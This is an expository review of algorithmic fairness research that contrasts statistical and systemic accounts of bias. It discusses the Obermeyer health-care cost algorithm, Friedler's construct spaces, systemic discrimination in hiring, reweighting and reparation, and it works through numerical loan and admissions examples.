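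An institution with a limited budget may have to choose between predicting better and helping more people. Narayanan cites work by Juan Perdomo, including a 2025 paper with Fischer-Abaigar and Kern, which shows that under certain conditions helping more people does more good. An invented example shows what the choice depends on. A job centre uses a score to fill 1,000 places on a training course, and 400 of the people it picks would otherwise be out of work for a year. For €200,000 it could buy a better model and reach 450 such people with the same number of places. It could instead spend the money on 200 more places at €1,000 each. If 30% of the next people on the list would otherwise be out of work for a year, the extra places would reach 60 more of them, compared with 50 more for the better model.

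In general, let M be the cost of the better model, c the cost of a place, q the share of long-term cases among the next people on the list, and Δ the number of extra cases that the better model would find. More places do more good when

q × M / c > Δ.

If a place cost €2,000, the extra places would reach only 30 long-term cases, and the money would be better spent on improving the model. Proponents of the systemic account therefore cannot assume that wider access is always the better investment. They can still argue that a team whose only task is to improve the model will never compare the two.

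### Can anyone test the institutional account?

A critic could object that this form of the systemic account fits any audit result. If an audit finds a gap, the institution is to blame, and if it finds none, the audit is a distraction from what the institution does. Narayanan concedes part of this. Many scholars say that small improvements to algorithms delay deeper reform, but he admits that this claim is hard to test and that fairness work in areas such as hiring may be ineffective rather than harmful. Comparing ten years of reform in cities that audit their algorithms and cities that do not might not settle the question, because cities that choose to audit probably differ in many other ways that affect reform.

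Narrower claims are easier to test than the claim that an entire system is at fault. In the reminder trials, researchers randomized a specific change and measured its effect, and an employer could do the same with a new appeals process. Selbst and colleagues accept that some social systems are too complex to model, and think people should strongly resist adding new technology to them. Following that advice leaves the old process in place, with whatever biases its officials have, as the defenders of COMPAS pointed out.

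Institutional reform is also slow. A lender might recalibrate a model in a few weeks, while segregated schools and housing take decades to change. Green says that his method gives no precise roadmap and that many of the reforms it suggests will not be achievable soon. He answers that reformers can choose small steps from a long list, each of which does some good by itself. This is a fair answer for a city deciding what to do about pretrial detention, but it does little for a loan applicant whom a bank will refuse tomorrow because of an error in her file.

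Some reforms outside the model also depend on what happens inside it. In *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness*, Dolata, Feuerriegel and Schwabe (2021) reviewed 310 articles and concluded that fairness depends on both the social and the technical parts of a decision process. They warn that a purely social approach can fail too. If a government forbids companies to collect data on race or sex, for instance, the companies cannot use the methods that check whether a model treats groups equally.

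*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that Wisconsin gave schools no set instructions on how to act on its dropout scores, and that nobody systematically recorded what help pupils received because of them. Perdomo and colleagues could estimate how a high-risk label affected graduation, but because of the missing records they could not tell whether a weak effect meant that the help didn't work or that schools offered none.

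## Can the two sources of bias be told apart?

Like the Wisconsin records, the Broward County arrest figures are incomplete. They do not show how much of the 12-point gap between Black and white defendants comes from what the defendants did and how much from whom the police caught. Supporters of the statistical account need to know this to decide how much to correct, and supporters of the systemic account need to know it to say how large a gap would remain with accurate data.

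### Traits, measurements and decisions

In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) express the problem mathematically. They distinguish three spaces. The construct space contains the traits that a decision-maker wants to base decisions on, such as an applicant's intelligence. The observed space contains the measurements that an algorithm must use instead, such as an IQ score. The decision space contains the possible results, such as admission and rejection.

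Their main example is a college that wants students with grit, roughly passion and perseverance. Researchers can't observe grit directly, so they ask people to rate themselves in a survey. The scores may be inaccurate, since a determined but modest applicant could rate herself lower than a lazy but boastful one does.

Each space also has a distance that measures how alike two people are for the purpose at hand. Friedler and colleagues call a procedure fair if people with similar traits get similar decisions. More exactly, for two small numbers ε and ε′, any two people whose traits are within ε of each other must get decisions within ε′ of each other. A college cannot check this because it does not know how far apart its applicants' traits are, so it has to assume something about those traits.

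### Two assumptions about a gap

One possible assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the distance between any two people's measurements is nearly the same as the distance between their traits. If so, the college can trust the scores. Random errors are a minor problem for this assumption, because statisticians have ordinary methods for dealing with them. A test that distorts one group's results more than another's is a more serious problem.

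Friedler and colleagues call this distortion structural bias, and measure it by dividing the distortion between groups by the average distortion within them. An exam would be biased in this sense if it took 40 points off every member of a single group, but not if it took 40 points off everyone. They cite research suggesting that some verbal questions in the SAT, an American college admission test, work differently for African American students. Despite its name, structural bias is a fault in measurement and therefore a kind of statistical bias, even if structural injustice caused it.

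Under the rival assumption, "we're all equal", the relevant traits have almost the same distribution in every group. Individuals still differ, but any large gap between the groups' scores must come from the test. Friedler and colleagues also allow another reading, in which the groups do differ but the college should treat them as if they did not, because applicants could not control the causes, such as a bad local school.

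The mathematics is the same on both readings, but each corresponds to a different reason for wanting demographic parity. One admissions officer might support equal admission rates because she distrusts the test, and another because she distrusts the schools.

A college can do harm by wrongly assuming either that its admissions test is accurate or that it is biased. If the scores are accurate and the groups differ, equal admission rates will turn away some applicants in favour of less able ones from the other group. If the test is biased, treating people with similar scores alike will carry the bias into the decisions. Friedler and colleagues proved general versions of both results and concluded that no procedure is safe under both assumptions.

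### Why the scores cannot decide

Suppose that applicants from group A average 600 on an admission test and applicants from group B average 560. Then

gap in scores (40) = gap in the trait + gap added by the test.

The college knows only the number on the left, the 40-point gap in scores. The groups may differ by 40 points in the trait and the test may be perfect, or the groups may be equal and the test may account for the whole gap. The trait could also account for 20 points and the test for 20, or the trait for 60 and the test for −20, if the test favors group B. All of these produce the same scores. Testing another million applicants would measure the gap more precisely but would not show how much of it comes from the test.

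If the test were accurate and the groups were equal, there would be no gap in scores, so at least one of these assumptions is false. Both may be false, since a biased test can widen a real difference, as Friedler and colleagues point out.

The college could later check whether the B students it admits earn the grades their scores predicted. But grades are measurements too, and if they understate the ability of B students as much as the test does, the grades will match the predictions even though both are wrong.

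Researchers who look for causes face the same difficulty. In *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (2020, included in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*), Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus imagine a dataset that lists people's country of origin, religion, type of work and visa outcome. Country influences religion, so without further assumptions, the data can look identical whether or not religion affects the visa decision. Finding out whether it does takes experiments or expert knowledge. Kusner and Loftus also recommend asking how strong an unmeasured influence would have to be to change a conclusion.

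In Broward County, the recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Assuming police never rearrested an innocent person, equal reoffending rates would produce this gap only if police caught Black reoffenders about 1.3 times as often as white reoffenders. Under the same assumption, a ratio of 1.1 would mean that some of the gap reflects a real difference in reoffending. The calculation does not establish the actual ratio, but it narrows the dispute about biased data to a question about policing that researchers could investigate.

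### The date of the trait

The college must also specify when an applicant is supposed to have the trait. Friedler and colleagues describe one college that wants students who are able and well prepared at admission, and another that wants students who had high potential at birth, whatever has happened to them since.

Suppose the whole 40-point gap exists because B pupils went to underfunded schools, which never taught them some of the material. The test is accurate for the college that wants prepared students, so the gap is societal bias, but for the college that wants potential at birth, the same 40 points are measurement error. The colleges agree about the scores and the schools, and differ only in which trait they want the test to measure. So nobody can divide a gap into statistical and societal parts, however much evidence they have, until someone has chosen that trait.

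### Is the construct space any use?

Poe and El Mestari (2023), in *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning*, think the framework causes more confusion than it removes. They say nobody can know what is in the construct space, so a claim that measurement has distorted it rests on an assumption. They also doubt that decision-makers are always interested in an abstract trait. A lender may care about default itself, and a college about grades. In those cases, there is no hidden trait such as "creditworthiness" for the data to misrepresent.

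Poe and El Mestari complain more broadly that researchers keep treating differences between groups as inaccuracies. If the groups differ in the population, a good model trained on a representative sample will reproduce the difference, and faulty measurement can only increase or reduce it. The remedy for faulty measurement is better measurement, and equalizing outcomes is a separate policy that needs its own moral defence. They accuse researchers who call a true value "biased" of drawing a moral conclusion from facts alone.

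The complaint about inaccuracies is partly unfair to Friedler and colleagues, who say that real differences and structural bias can coexist. They also offer an alternative reading of "we're all equal" in which the gap is real. And there can be evidence about a trait even if nobody can see it. Doctors can't see pain, for example, yet they have better and worse ways of judging it. But Poe and El Mestari are right that an institution may want the measured quantity itself. This possibility mattered in the best-known case in which researchers did find outside evidence.

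### The algorithm that predicted costs

Many American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use software to choose the patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

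The researchers worked with a large academic hospital and had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. Unusually, they could see the algorithm's inputs, its outputs and what it was trained to predict. The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs for the next year. The hospital automatically put forward patients at or above the 97th percentile of scores and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

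The algorithm's score was roughly calibrated by race as a predictor of cost. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. An auditor with only the insurance claims would therefore have found little wrong.

The hospital's medical records, however, showed that Black patients at the 97th percentile had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at a given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate prediction of cost understated how ill Black patients were.

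Obermeyer and colleagues used a simulation to measure the effect on the programme. They took a white patient just above the threshold and a Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

That figure shows how large the disparity was, but a hospital should not expect a new model to reach it. The simulation used the patients' actual conditions, which a model has to predict. When the researchers trained models of their own on different labels, again without race, the changes were smaller:

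| What the model predicts | Black share of patients at or above the 97th percentile | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

(The last two columns cover everyone the model placed in the highest-risk group, Black and white.)

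Doctors corrected little of the problem. Enrolled patients were 19.2% Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the bias. Black patients in that data had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A label combining health and cost cut this excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

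### What the medical records added

In Friedler's terms, a count of chronic conditions is another measurement, and patients' true need for care remains unobserved. The records helped because they showed a different racial gap in need than the costs did, so the two measures could not both be accurate. There were good reasons to think the costs were at fault. Patients with less access to care will cost less than equally ill patients with more access. Any single medical test may also give different results for equally ill patients of different races, but a flaw in one test would not explain why diagnoses, blood pressure and several laboratory results all showed a gap in the same direction.

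The records may understate the gap. A patient has to see a doctor to get a diagnosis, so people with poor access to care probably have more unrecorded illnesses. The blood tests reduce this problem only for people who had them.

Lenders and courts rarely have a second measure like this. A lender can get one for reliability by tracing unrecorded repayments, as in the loan example, but a court has no equivalent of a blood test to establish whether someone committed a burglary.

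### Why both accounts claim the case

Supporters of the statistical account can treat this as a clear case of a wrong label, because the hospital wanted to know who was ill but trained its model on who was expensive. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that such biases can be fixed by changing the data, particularly the labels. The manufacturer's figure was cut by 84% without reforming American medicine.

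Supporters of the systemic account can ask why the label was wrong. Kusner and Loftus answer that systemic racism has impeded Black patients' access to treatment. Carey and Wu (2022), in *The Fairness Field Guide*, cite distrust of the health-care system and direct discrimination. Obermeyer and colleagues also list several likely causes. All the patients had insurance, but poor patients may lack transport or be unable to leave work or children. Race may also matter independently of income. In one randomized trial, Black patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when their doctor was Black.

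The two explanations are compatible because they concern different steps in the same process. Unequal access lowered spending on Black patients, and the developers then used spending as a proxy for need. Either equal access or a better label would have made the scores much less distorted.

As with the two colleges, whether the data were "biased" depends on the trait being measured. The cost figures were an accurate measure of what hospitals spent, but carried societal bias. They had statistical bias when used to measure who needed care.

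Poe and El Mestari's objection about what institutions want applies here, because saving money was one aim of the programmes. A hospital that cared only about total costs could say that its algorithm measured the right thing. Obermeyer and colleagues argue that these programmes work mainly by preventing medical emergencies, and increase some other kinds of spending. Even a hospital that wants to save money would therefore have reason to predict avoidable costs instead of total costs. That change raises the Black share of the highest-risk group from 14.1% to 21.0%. The further increase to 26.7% depends on deciding that the programme is for the sick.

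### Direct and systemic discrimination

The health-care study found a disparity and proposed likely causes. Three economists have tried to go further and measure how much of a disparity comes from earlier discrimination. Bohren, Hull and Imas (2024), in *Systemic Discrimination*, picture society as a network of decisions, in which a school's decision affects what an employer sees and the employer's affects what a lender sees. They pick one decision to study and define three quantities:

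- Direct discrimination occurs when the decision-maker treats two people differently although their files are identical except for the group they belong to.
- Total discrimination is the difference in average treatment between groups of people who were equally qualified at some chosen starting point.
- Systemic discrimination is the part of the total that would remain if the decision-maker applied one rule to everyone. It exists because earlier discrimination has changed what is in the files, or the people themselves.

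It follows that total discrimination = direct discrimination + systemic discrimination.

They illustrate this with cancer screening. A nurse interviews each patient and writes a risk rating, which a doctor uses to decide whether to recommend a test. Suppose white and Black patients have the same medical histories, but nurses take the white patients' accounts more seriously. Suppose also that doctors recommend the test to white patients rated medium or high, but to Black patients only if they are rated high.

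| | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Rated low | 40% | 60% |
| Rated medium | 30% | 20% |
| Rated high | 30% | 20% |
| Recommended for the test | 60% | 20% |

The total gap is 40 points. If doctors applied the white patients' rule to everyone, they would recommend the test to 40% of Black patients. The gap would shrink to 20 points, all caused by the nurses' bias, so 20 points are systemic and 20 are direct. If doctors instead applied the stricter rule to everyone, they would recommend the test to 30% of white patients and 20% of Black patients, which makes 10 points systemic and 30 direct. Both splits are valid, because the nurses' bias has a larger effect under the white patients' rule. Bohren and colleagues suggest that a researcher can average the two, which here gives 15 systemic points and 25 direct.

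The choice of starting point can matter even more. In their own version of the story, three economists study the same clinic and reach different findings, each correct for what it measures. The first gives doctors identical files for Black and white patients and finds slight discrimination against white patients, because the doctors partly allow for the nurses' habits. The second sends patients with identical histories to see both nurse and doctor, and finds slight discrimination against Black patients. The third compares patients who have the same true cancer status, and finds that white patients are much more likely to be recommended for the test. Black patients know less about cancer in their families, because their parents and grandparents saw fewer doctors.

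### Callbacks from car firms

Bohren and colleagues applied the method to hiring in the American car trade, which an earlier study had found to have an especially large racial gap in callbacks. They sent fictitious applications to advertised jobs, varying whether the applicant's name was distinctively white or Black and whether the CV listed one previous job. These shares of applications received a callback:

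| | White names | Black names |
|---|---|---|
| No experience | 25.6% | 13.2% |
| One previous job | 31% | 27% |

A researcher who tested only experienced applicants would report direct discrimination of 4 percentage points. But Black applicants find it harder to get a first job, so fewer of them have experience to list. To estimate how many do, Bohren and colleagues counted local openings and surveyed 107 hiring managers about how often a callback leads to an offer. The managers' answers averaged 55% for applicants without experience and 71% for those with it.

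These figures give a white beginner about a 14% chance of an offer per application and a Black beginner about 7%. If each application is a separate chance, about 70% of white beginners and 45% of Black beginners would have an offer after eight applications, the median number of local openings. The gap would be smaller after a single application, when hardly anyone would have an offer, and after 50, when almost everyone would. Earlier discrimination therefore matters most in places with a moderate number of jobs. At the median, Bohren and colleagues found that roughly half of the total discrimination in later hiring was systemic.

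The estimate applies to firms chosen for their record of discrimination, so the American labour market as a whole may look different. The racial gap in experience is also calculated rather than observed by following real workers from a first job to a second. Still, the study traces part of a difference between applicants to a particular earlier wrong, which a table of hiring rates cannot do. A hiring algorithm that ignored names but favoured experience would not discriminate directly, but it would still pass on that part of the difference.

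The distinction between direct and systemic discrimination differs from the one between statistical and societal bias, because systemic discrimination can produce either kind of bias. Bohren and colleagues distinguish two ways earlier discrimination can work, both of which count as systemic. It can change the information about people who are equally productive, as when nurses write misleading notes, and this produces statistical bias. It can also change how productive people are, as when a firm denies someone training, and this produces societal bias.

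The car-trade experiment does not show why employers called back more people with a previous job. The job may have taught them something, or it may only have looked good on a CV. If it only looked good, a model that predicts job performance should give it less weight for Black applicants. If it taught them something, lacking that experience is a real disadvantage, and accurate data will show it. To find out which, an employer would have to hire people with and without experience and compare their work.

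### Measured bias as evidence about society

Ziosi, in *Rethinking algorithmic bias*, proposes treating measured bias as evidence of wider disparities, not only as a fault to remove. For example, if a credit model predicts more defaults in a poor district, a government could take this as a reason to widen access to financial services there.

The health-care case gives the proposal some support, since an audit of software led researchers to a gap of $1,801 a year in spending between equally ill Black and White patients. But Obermeyer and colleagues note that other researchers had known for at least two decades that less is spent on Black patients with the same needs, so the audit's contribution was to show where this disparity was causing new harm.

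Ziosi and Dasha Pruss studied how people use such evidence in Chicago, where researchers had built an algorithm to forecast crime. Its developers had reported signs of "enforcement bias", meaning that police treated some neighbourhoods differently from others. Ziosi and Pruss interviewed 18 people from community organizations, universities and the public sector, who used this finding in six ways. Some wanted to distribute patrols more evenly, while others wanted to abandon predictive policing altogether. Some took the finding as a reason to treat crime as a product of poverty and racism, and to spend more on housing, schools and health care. Others used it to expose police misconduct, or to argue for restorative justice. Some used it to defend existing practice, arguing that police go where the crime is.

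Eighteen interviews are too few to show how common each view is, but Friedler and colleagues would predict this disagreement. People who defend the patrols assume that enforcement reflects crime, while their opponents assume that it reflects police decisions, or that the crime itself reflects injustice. The finding alone does not show which assumption is right, so anyone who cites it as evidence also has to argue for one of them.

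Ziosi proposes giving priority to the interests and knowledge of communities affected by imprisonment. Their members may well know things that no dataset records, such as which offences police ignore in other districts, and researchers could follow up these reports. But giving priority to their interests is a judgment about whom policy should serve, and it cannot show how much of a gap in arrests is real.

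Statistical and systemic bias are also evidence of different things. If a lender's model overestimates defaults in a formerly redlined district, the error shows a fault in the model or its records, and the district may be less poor than it looks. If the model is accurate and defaults there really are more common, the higher default rate is better evidence of lasting economic harm, though a fairness audit that checks only calibration would report no bias.

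## Does the source of a bias decide the remedy?

A lender that learns why one group defaults more often still has to decide what to do. The obvious rule is to fix a bias at its source, by improving bad records or reforming an unjust society. The table lists the remedies a researcher would consider for each diagnosis, and what they would mean for the lender with 1,000 applicants from each of groups A and B.

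| Diagnosis | Remedy | What the lender could do |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Better data | Trace the repayments that no bank recorded |
| Statistical | A new label | Predict repayment of any debt, not only bank loans |
| Statistical | Reweighting | Count B's good payers more heavily in training |
| Statistical | A constraint or new thresholds | Require equal error rates, or approve B applicants at a lower score |
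| Systemic | A different decision | Offer smaller instalments instead of a refusal |
| Systemic | More resources | Put more money into loans, or into savings schemes for B |
| Systemic | Appeals | Let refused applicants bring new evidence |
| Systemic | Non-use | Stop using the score |
| Systemic | Redress | Compensate people for what discrimination cost them |

In practice, people use both technical and institutional remedies, whether the bias comes from a statistical fault or an injustice. A lender that knows its records are wrong could use an institutional remedy, letting refused applicants bring a letter from a shopkeeper they repaid, without correcting the records. A lender troubled by decades of job discrimination could make a technical change and lower the threshold for group B.

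### Reweighting the records

Reweighting makes some past cases count more than others in training. A lender with few B files might do this to make up for the small number. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, use weights for another purpose, to remove a difference in outcomes between groups. For a person in group s with outcome c,

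weight = (people in group s × people with outcome c) / (all people × people in group s with outcome c).

If group and outcome were unrelated, every weight would be 1. A combination that is rarer than it would be in that case gets a weight above 1. In their example, an employer accepts four of five men and two of five women. An accepted woman gets a weight of 5 × 6 / (10 × 2) = 1.5 and a rejected woman gets 0.67, while an accepted man gets 0.75 and the one rejected man gets 2. In the weighted data, the employer accepts 60% of each sex.

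Kamiran and Calders recommend such methods both when records are flawed and when they accurately reflect unequal circumstances. In one of their examples, an employment bureau has records from companies that favoured white men for senior posts. In another, one interviewer in a medical survey diagnoses anxiety more readily than his colleagues, so patients in his area look more anxious than they are. In a third, a bank uses ethnicity to guess whether a borrower's family would help with the mortgage if he lost his job. This guess makes the bank's model more accurate, but Kamiran and Calders object to it on ethical and legal grounds.

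Reweighting equalizes the recorded repayment rates whether the gap between them comes from recording errors or from a real difference in repayment. The lender's uncorrected records show 800 good payers out of 1,000 in group A and 500 out of 1,000 in group B, and reweighting sets both rates to 65%. The true rates are 80% and 60%, so A's rate falls by 15 points even though its records were right, partly because B's records missed 100 good payers. If the lender corrects B's records first, reweighting sets both rates to 70%.

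Equal rates in the training data do not guarantee equal decisions either. After the corrected records are reweighted, B's high band scores 93% and its low band 51%, while A's high band scores 84% and its low band 28%. With a threshold of 70%, the lender approves the same people as before. Kamiran and Calders say only that balanced data are likely to produce more balanced predictions.

In their experiments, one of the more effective methods was "massaging", which changes the labels. It starts with borderline cases and changes the same number of labels in each group until the recorded rates match. In the lender's uncorrected records, that would take 150 changes in each group. But only 100 labels are wrong, all in B, so at least 200 of the 300 changes would replace a true label with a false one.

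### Measures that keep a bias and measures that change it

Many fairness measures also take the labels for granted. In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021) call a measure "bias preserving" if a model that reproduces every label without a mistake always satisfies it, and "bias transforming" if such a model might fail it. They count 13 of the 20 measures in a 2018 review as bias preserving, though two of these qualify only if perfect prediction is possible without the protected attribute.

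A model that perfectly reproduces the lender's uncorrected records would approve 800 people from A and 500 from B. Measured against those records, it makes no errors, so it satisfies calibration and error-rate parity, but it rejects 100 people from B who would repay. A model that perfectly reproduces the corrected records would approve 800 and 600, and would also satisfy both measures. Both models fail demographic parity. A model can therefore satisfy a bias-preserving measure whether the gap in the labels comes from unrecorded repayments or from poverty.

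Wachter and colleagues conclude that anyone relying on such a measure should first decide whether the labels are acceptable. They connect the two kinds of measure with formal and substantive equality in law, a contrast that Green also uses. They also note that a lender can check demographic parity by counting its approvals, but to learn its true error rates it would have to lend to some people it wants to refuse.

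Bias-transforming measures include demographic parity, counterfactual fairness and conditional demographic parity. The last requires equal approval rates across groups for people who share a chosen characteristic, such as salary. Wachter and colleagues warn that developers could choose a characteristic that suits them.

*Algorithmic Fairness and Color-blind Racism* (2024) objects that the technical meaning of "bias transforming" is unclear. The test is exact, but it groups fairness criteria by a property they lack, and criteria in the group can conflict. For example, if applicants from group B earn less, a lender could approve equal shares of each group at every salary and still approve far fewer people from B overall. *Privilege Scores* (2025) also asks for a more explicit account, and proposes measuring individuals' privilege to decide whom bias-transforming methods should help.

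### Three remedies for the loan gap

Correcting the lender's records narrows the gap between the groups' recorded repayment rates from 30 percentage points to 20. If the old model had used the same two bands, it could have put only 200 of the 1,000 B applicants in the high band, since 90% of 200 plus 40% of 800 equals the 500 good payers on record. The correction would then double B's approval rate, from 20% to 40%. This estimate leaves out the cost of finding the missing repayments and assumes that people who repay a shopkeeper will also repay a bank.

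The other 20 points remain. The lender could approve 60% of each group, still making 1,200 loans in total, by refusing 200 A applicants from the high band and approving 200 B applicants from the low band. Or it could offer better terms, such as smaller instalments. Suppose these would raise the chance of repaying from 40% to 90% for 200 B applicants in the low band, moving them into the high one.

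The table compares these options for a lender that gains €300 from each repaid loan and loses €700 on each default. The lender breaks even when a borrower has a 70% chance of repaying, so it uses 70% as its threshold.

| | Corrected model | 60% of each group | Better terms for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans to A | 800 | 600 | 800 |
| Loans to B | 400 | 600 | 600 |
| Defaults in A | 80 | 60 | 80 |
| Defaults in B | 40 | 160 | 60 |
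| Profit, before the cost of the terms | €240,000 | €140,000 | €280,000 |

Approving 60% of each group raises defaults from 120 to 220. In group B, 80 more good payers get loans, but so do 120 more people who default, and 180 good payers in group A no longer get loans. Whether group B benefits overall depends on how much the loans help the 80 and how much default harms the 120, which the table doesn't show.

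In *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, Kasy (2024) argues that most definitions of fairness have this gap. In his view, they encode the decision-maker's interests, such as profit, and researchers should instead measure how automated decisions change the distribution of welfare. For this lender, that would mean following the borrowers for several years after the loan.

Better terms look best in the table, with 60% of B approved and 90% of those borrowers repaying. They also raise B's base rate from 60% to 70%, because 100 more people would now repay. Moving a threshold cannot do that. But the extra profit is only €40,000, so the terms pay for themselves only if they cost less than €200 for each of the 200 borrowers. (A subsidy could cover a higher cost, if someone were willing to pay it.)

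The calculation also assumes the lender knows which 200 people the terms would help. The lender can't learn this from past loans on the old terms, so it would need a trial. Some of the 200 low-band applicants in group A might also benefit from the same terms.

Better terms would work equally well if the B applicants had low savings because they were young. The result depends on whether smaller instalments help people repay, so the cause of the low savings affects the result only if it changes whether smaller instalments help. The cause is more directly relevant to who ought to pay for the terms.

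### What researchers and practitioners choose

In *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness*, Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) point out that computer scientists and machine-learning researchers have paid the most attention to algorithmic bias, and that their fields typically focus on the design of algorithms. In the count by Wachter and colleagues, most measures compare a model with its labels, which fits this focus. *Privilege Scores* reports growing interest in methods that treat existing inequality as something to correct.

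The available software also concentrates on the remedies in the upper half of the table. *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (2025) describes tools that measure bias and then adjust the data before training, the model during training, or the threshold afterwards. One toolkit, AI Fairness 360, has more than 70 measures of bias. *Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects* (2025) catalogues 62 interventions, some that analyse a system and others that offer guidance. An engineer can use such a tool to move a threshold, but not to fund smaller instalments.

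There is less evidence about what companies do with these tools. *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (2025) interviewed people who build recommendation systems at big technology companies. It asked whether they preferred to fix data or models, and a separate question about barriers let them mention other problems. Interviews like these may make practice look better than it is. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), which recruited through LinkedIn and personal contacts, warns that volunteers may care more about fairness than their colleagues and may overstate what they do.

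### Algorithmic reparation

Davis, Williams and Yang (2021) argue in *Algorithmic Reparation* that most work on fairness assumes society already rewards merit, so only human prejudice and faulty statistics need fixing. They call this "algorithmic idealism". They would instead use models to direct resources to people whom society has systematically denied them, and give up any model that can't serve that end. They also draw on intersectionality, the theory that disadvantages of race, sex and class interact, so a remedy designed for women in general may miss disadvantages that Black women face.

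Davis and colleagues' main example is Amazon's abandoned hiring tool, which the company began building in 2014. Amazon removed sex from the data, but the model learned from ten years of records about a mostly male workforce and marked down applicants who had gone to a women's college. Davis and colleagues would instead make gender a primary variable. The tool would raise the scores of women, trans and non-binary applicants, perhaps lower scores for stereotypically masculine traits, and also adjust for race, age and disability. If Amazon could not do this, Davis and colleagues would not want it to use machine learning in hiring. For risk scores like COMPAS, they suggest a higher threshold for classifying Black defendants as high risk, and an adjustment for heavier policing of poor neighbourhoods.

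Demographic parity and reparation can both use the familiar tools of weights and thresholds, but they differ in when the lender should stop adjusting them. Under demographic parity, the lender stops when it approves 60% of each group. The stopping point for reparation would depend on what members of B have lost, and the loan files don't contain that information.

In law, reparation usually requires an identifiable wrongdoer, identifiable victims and a link between them. Davis and colleagues drop this requirement because structural injustice rarely meets it. That seems reasonable when arguing that society should act, but it leaves open how much one lender owes and when it has paid. In *Redress and worldmaking*, Zhang (2023) notes that philosophers disagree about what reparations are, and compares approaches in housing.

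A loan may also be a poor form of redress. Unlike a job obtained through a higher score, a loan obtained through a lower threshold has to be repaid, and more than half of the extra borrowers from the low band would default. If employers' discrimination cost members of B their savings, a grant would replace some of the money without the risk of default.

Technical corrections do not end inequality, and Davis and colleagues say that they "invariably fall short". But the new label for the health-care algorithm removed most of the racial gap in illness at a given score. Davis and colleagues cite the improvement in face-analysis programs after Buolamwini's audits as one success of their own approach, but that improvement was also a correction of errors. Davis and Williams (2026), in *The Injustice of Fairness*, still maintain that efforts at fairness have been unsuccessful.

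### Should fairness change the prediction?

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argue in *Algorithmic Fairness* that a preference for equity can change how an institution uses a prediction, for example by setting different thresholds for different groups, but should not change the prediction itself. On this view, boosting scores mixes the prediction with the decision about how to use it. The argument applies whatever caused the gap between the groups.

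To follow their reasoning, suppose the lender has decided to make 600 loans to group B. Whether it wants to repair an injustice or to win new customers, it will do better to choose the 600 people most likely to repay, which requires the most accurate ranking it can get. Distorting the scores will at best leave the ranking unchanged, and at worst put defaulters ahead of good payers.

They also argue against excluding race from the model's inputs. Having little record of bank borrowing might be a bad sign in group A but mean little in group B, where people borrow from savings clubs. A model without data on group membership will treat two applicants with such records alike and underrate the one from B. In an example from college admissions, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues found that including variables such as race can increase both equity and efficiency.

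Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, give a general proof. They imagine a planner with a limited number of places who cares more about good outcomes in one group than in another. She should approve a person when

weight of the person's group × predicted chance of a good outcome

is above a single cut-off. The weight expresses her concern for equity, and changing it changes only the threshold for each group.

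Applying the formula to the lender shows how strong a preference equal approval requires. Replacing an A applicant who has a 90% chance of repaying with a B applicant who has a 40% chance makes sense only if a repaid loan in B is worth at least 0.9 / 0.4 = 2.25 times as much as one in A. At a weight above 2.25, the planner would approve everyone in B before anyone in A. So a lender that insists on approving exactly 60% of each group probably wants something other than to maximize a weighted total of repaid loans.

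Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023), in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, also separate making a prediction from using it, because in their view unfairness comes from the use. Someone who builds fairness into a model's training has to assume a particular decision rule. If a bank later changes its interest rate, and with it the threshold for approving loans, approval rates that were equal across groups may no longer be.

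The proof by Rambachan and colleagues also covers biased labels, but here the source of the bias matters again. They would train the best predictor of the recorded outcome, then adjust its predictions according to what they believe about the error. In the loan records, the bank counted only five of every six good payers in B, so dividing the recorded rate of 50% by 5/6 gives the true rate of 60%. The training is the same whatever the source of the bias, but a lender that doesn't know why B's rate is low cannot make the adjustment.

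Rambachan and colleagues also assume that everyone agrees on which outcome matters, and they cite the health-care algorithm as a case where people may disagree. Changing that algorithm's label from cost to illness, partly for reasons of fairness, changed the prediction. If one replies that the hospital should always have wanted to predict illness, the argument about fairness becomes an argument about the choice of label, which the theorem assumes is settled.

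### When the type of error matters

*Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (Liao and Naghizadeh, 2022) studies whether fairness constraints still work when a firm, such as a lender, suspects that its records are wrong but does not know by how much. In the paper's model, the firm uses faulty data to choose a threshold for each group, subject to a fairness constraint. The paper then checks whether those thresholds satisfy the constraint on accurate data.

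| Error in the training data | Equal approval rates | Equal false negative rates | Equal false positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some good payers in the disadvantaged group recorded as defaulters | Hold | Hold | Fail |
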